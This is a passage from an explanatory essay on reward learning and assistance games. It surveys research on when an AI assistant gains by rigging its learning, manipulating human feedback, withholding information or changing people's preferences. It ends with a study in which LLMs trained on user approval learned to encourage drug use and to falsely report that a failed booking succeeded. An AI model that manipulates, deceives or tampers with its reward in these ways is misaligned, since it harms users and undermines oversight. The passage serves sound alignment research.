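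Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it. The best policy for a riggable process doesn't always do it either. But they prove that a process is riggable if and only if replacing its reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, can make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

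They also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour, the agent can put in one it wrote itself. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, changing the contents achieves nothing. In general, the designers choose a harmless default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

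A small simulation compares this counterfactual agent with a standard one. On a grid of twelve squares, money lies just north of the start and a stethoscope just south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A standard agent that asks neither parent gives each reward function half weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so it pursues whichever career she would name. The experimenters treat her answer as the correct one.

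| What the parents will say | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know from experience what the mother will say. The standard agent still walks over to hear it, because only an answer it has received can change its reward function. In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents and takes the money, since half of 10 is more than it could get as a doctor. In the third, it asks the father, who disagrees with the mother half the time, because he is closer.

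The 2.45 depends on the experimenters' decision to trust the mother. If they had trusted the father, the standard agent would have earned 5.2. The first two results don't depend on that decision, because going straight to the money beats the detour under both reward functions, and taking the money when both parents say "doctor" is wrong whichever parent is right. However, the standard agent is not a CIRL agent. It turns a parent's answer directly into a reward function, which is the kind of fixed rule that Christiano had set aside.

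The remedy has drawbacks. A learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* adds that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction from its user if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

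### Whether a CIRL agent can rig its learning

A CIRL game with a fixed θ and a correct human model meets Armstrong's definition of uninfluenceable learning. We can treat θ and the way the human acts on it as part of the environment. The robot cannot change either, and its belief about θ follows from its belief about which environment it is in. It therefore cannot rig its learning, and its best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also lists CIRL as a way to build an uninfluenceable process.

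In a 2020 exchange with Stuart Armstrong in the comments on *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah claimed that an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig the learning process relative to that game's prior. He did not claim that anyone who writes down an assistance game automatically gets a safe system. Armstrong agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things truly beyond the agent's influence, but warned that many processes only look like that. For example, an agent might start out undecided between giving people cake and giving them death, and update on what its programmer says. The agent seems to be learning a fact, but it can choose the result by controlling the programmer.

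Most of the dispute is therefore about whether a real system would meet the condition. But an agent that meets it can still be unsafe, because the condition is defined relative to the agent's own prior. Taylor's two-model agent is riggable, since it can predict that administering heroin will raise its estimate of how much the human likes the drug. The agent in *Heroin model* forces heroin on the human even though it is not riggable, as it updates a single prior over preferences that it treats as fixed.

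The outcome thus depends mostly on the human model, which the agent cannot learn from data alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent never observes the true reward, so its designer has to specify how the user's feedback depends on that reward. The model suggested for CIRL, in which users act more or less rationally, does not describe feedback that the agent has tampered with. Armstrong argues in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020) that an agent needs a joint prior over what people want and how they act, and that supplying one means making the assumptions that behaviour cannot provide.

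Recent theory still relies on preferences that are fixed in advance. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* lets preferences change between rounds, but only in a sequence set before the game begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance without that restriction.

An agent whose learning is uninfluenceable can also have reasons to act on the human. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the 2020 paper, imagines an agent whose reward is the amount its teacher smiles. The agent cannot change this reward function, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but the reward function is a bad one, so the agent gains by injecting the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. An agent that pursues the right reward function may still have reason to seek more information about it. Under the assumptions of *Reward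 Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a CIRL-style agent's only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative, and one way to do that is to interrogate the user by force.

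## Later results on when an assistant gains by influencing the human

Later papers relax the assumptions of a standard CIRL game one at a time: that the robot can predict how the human will act, that both players see the whole world, and that the human's preferences never change. The work on partial observation and changing preferences comes largely from Berkeley, with Russell as a co-author. It addresses the same question as Everitt and Armstrong but is not a reply to either.

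### When the agent is unsure how people respond to manipulation

Some tampering with a signal preserves all the information in it, although Russell argued that tampering loses information. Suppose a chatbot gets its user to ask for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It serves the user as well as a chatbot that obeyed without manipulating them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example of this kind, in which a CIRL agent manipulates a person and may do harm as a result.

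An operator wants 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3. The agent decides whether to manipulate the operator, receives a report of what they want, and then picks 0, 1 or 2 itself. An operator whom the agent leaves alone reports accurately. Manipulation shifts the report, and the agent considers two kinds of operator, who differ only in the direction of the shift:

| What the operator wants | Report if left alone | Manipulated report, upward shift | Manipulated report, downward shift |
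|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Carey and Everitt describe the second operator in the text of their example as accurate even under manipulation. However, the policy they call optimal for that operator works only if the report shifts downwards, and their figure caption also describes manipulation as changing the report.

An agent that leaves the operator alone and follows the report earns 2/3 on average with either kind of operator. An agent that manipulates the operator and then correctly undoes the shift earns more than 2/3. Both agents learn the preference exactly, so the extra reward must come from the manipulation itself. An agent that undoes the shift in the wrong direction misreads every report and earns −2/3 on average, whereas shutting down earns 0.

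According to Carey and Everitt, the agent manipulates as soon as it considers one kind of operator more likely than the other. Its prior affects only how it then reads the report. This requires a large gain from manipulation. Let v be the average reward for manipulating and reading the report correctly, and p the probability the agent gives to the kind of operator it is betting on. Manipulation is the better choice when

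p × v − (1 − p) × 2/3 > 2/3, or p > 4 ÷ (3v + 2)

If v is 1, the agent must be more than 80% sure. Being just over 50% sure is enough only if v is at least 2. An agent that is properly unsure how people behave under manipulation will therefore often not manipulate them. The harm comes from confidence in a wrong model of the human, as in Armstrong's heroin example.

The honest policy earns 2/3 whichever operator the agent meets. To secure behaviour like this, Carey and Everitt propose that the agent must shut down on request, make sure that people request shutdown whenever it would be better for them, and never make shutdown harmful to them. They acknowledge that checking these constraints requires the human's true utility function, which the agent doesn't have. They also acknowledge that the constraints permit some manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people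 into giving it more computing power, so long as the overall effect was good.

### When each side sees only part of the world

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) find that an assistant that completely shares the human's goals must sometimes keep information from her.

They say an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and on immediate reward but give the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state of the world could produce the second from the first by discarding detail or adding noise, but couldn't produce the first from the second that way.

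Emmons and colleagues distinguish this interference from deception. They prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, so that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Interference leaves her less certain but not systematically wrong. This guarantee does not hold if she is mistaken about the policy.

One reason to interfere is to pass on something that only the assistant knows. Suppose a human wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors, and asks her computer for a list of available versions. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software. It cannot tell her, but it can remove the incompatible ones from the list. If only one of four available versions is compatible and she picks at random, she succeeds a quarter of the time with the full list and every time with the shortened one.

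This incentive disappears if the assistant sees nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can send her any message without reducing their shared reward. Emmons and colleagues doubt that real communication is ever that easy or clear. The interference also disappears if we judge whole policies instead of single actions. Someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn something from the short list that she couldn't learn from the full one. There is always an optimal pair of strategies without interference in this sense.

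An assistant with no private information to convey may even gain by revealing its own failures. Suppose it installs software on a machine with logging off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, or do nothing and earn 0. Running the experiment without knowing whether the installation worked would average −0.5, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages 0.5. By contrast, training a system on human approval can reward it for hiding error messages.

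The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In one example, she is choosing between two CPU machines from different makers on a shared cluster. She cares a little about the maker and a lot about whether a machine is built for GPU or CPU work. The assistant will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her, and doesn't know which she prefers. It can find out by making one of the two CPU machines look like a GPU machine and watching which one she picks.

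Suppose getting the maker the human prefers is worth 1, and later getting the type of machine she prefers is worth 10. If the assistant shows her the true options, she gets the maker she likes, but the assistant has to guess the type later, for an average of 1 + 5 = 6. If it disguises one machine, she gets the maker she likes only half the time, but the assistant learns which type she prefers, for an average of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

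Here the assistant does gain by manipulating a human signal, because the manipulation makes her choice more informative. Russell's argument, by contrast, concerned tampering that leaves the agent knowing less. Although the assistant aims to serve her interests, a person who took the display at face value would wrongly believe that the GPU machine it shows exists.

The assistant's incentive to influence the human disappears if both can communicate freely. Letting only the assistant send messages is not enough, because the human has the information the assistant lacks. The incentive also disappears if the human plays optimally, for instance by picking the first CPU machine to signal that she prefers GPUs. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, since she and the assistant would need to share a code that overrode her preference between the available machines.

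Human error gives the assistant another reason to interfere. In the model of error that Emmons and colleagues use, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected reward. At β = 0 the human chooses at random, and as β rises she makes fewer mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so she values that setting at 4. With β = 1, her average rewards are:

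- manual: 1/2 × 1 × 0.731 + 1/2 × 7 × 0.999 ≈ 3.86;
- summary: 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93.

The summary does better because she makes more mistakes when she knows that little is at stake. Someone who never made mistakes would average 4 with either. Short of perfect accuracy, making fewer mistakes does not reliably remove the incentive to interfere. For every value of β, Emmons and colleagues construct a game in which the best assistant interferes, even though neither player has private information. More mistakes do not always strengthen the incentive either. With β = 0.1, the manual in this example averages 2.60 and the summary 2.39, so an assistant with the wrong estimate of β could withhold information that would have helped.

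Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a set number of products, those with the lowest second quality as far as it can tell. The human then picks from the rest by the quality she can see. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. In one experiment they varied β from 0.01 to 100 with an assistant that saw the second quality of two products. In another they varied the number of products whose second quality the assistant saw, from zero to five.

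When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to choosing for her. When she was more accurate, hiding too many wasted what she knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it hid, and one with more private information had reason to hide more. The rules of the game give these exact averages for a human who chooses at random and for one who always picks the best product she can see:

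| Human's choice | Second qualities the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Best visible | 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Best visible | 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Best visible | 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

The gains for an accurate human are small, and the game involved no real people. A real assistant might withhold information for bad reasons as well as good ones, so Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

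### When the assistant can change what people want

θ stays fixed in all these examples, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let it change in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the AI's action affects both the next state of the world and the person's next θ, which now stands for everything about the person's state of mind that affects how they judge outcomes. The same event can therefore be good under one θ and bad under another.

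Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At first he would hate this, so the first showing gives a reward of −100. Afterwards he likes it, and each further showing gives 100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur, it gains by influencing him from the third step, when the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and after ten steps the total is 800. Bob's approval is genuine by then, so the system is not misreading him.

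Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead, and find a problem with each:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Can lock people into old preferences or make them unhappy |
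| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | May allow little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Limits what the AI can do, and can still favour influence such as clickbait |
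| Privileged reward | Those the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which are correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

The initial-reward objective resembles Russell's proposal to serve a person's original reward function. It removes the incentive to make people easier to please, but not every incentive to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then dislikes the life, valuing it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps him in it. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, a system with this objective keeps him one.

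ParetoUD is the most cautious option. It allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. It then excludes any policy if another allowed policy is better for one version and no worse for the others. In Bob's case, this leaves only inaction, because his two sets of preferences disagree completely.

More learning would not solve the problem, since Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every θ and how its actions would change it. Recording θ as part of the state and writing a single reward function for everything would not help either, because someone would still have to decide which θ counts. No one can decide that from the payoffs alone, because the influence on Bob could look like a benefit if the same payoffs had a different story behind them.

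Even asking people what they want may affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate but not when they heard the equivalent death rate. They argue that designers should regulate both how AI systems shape preferences and how well they satisfy them.

The guarantees in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* do not cover influence of this kind. In a game with three possible preferences and two human actions, an adversary who chooses preferences in response to play can make the human and assistant score at least 1/6 of a point less per round, on average, than the best fixed strategies in hindsight. This worst-case result does not show that an assistant would gain by changing anyone's preferences.

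The assistant in that paper also differs from a standard CIRL robot in that it sees the shared reward after each round and learns from it directly. Like any reinforcement learner, it would gain by corrupting that reward if it could. This problem does not arise in the paper because the observed reward is always the true one.

### Language models trained on user approval

Language models trained on user feedback are not CIRL agents, because their training treats approval as the reward itself. They show what can happen without the protection that Russell proposed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use when a user would approve, and to claim that a failed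 booking had succeeded. When only 2% of users were open to such tactics, it learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else. Filtering out harmful conversations during training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extend the concern to language models that compete for audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with real people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often models use manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, but do not test whether training on user feedback is the cause.
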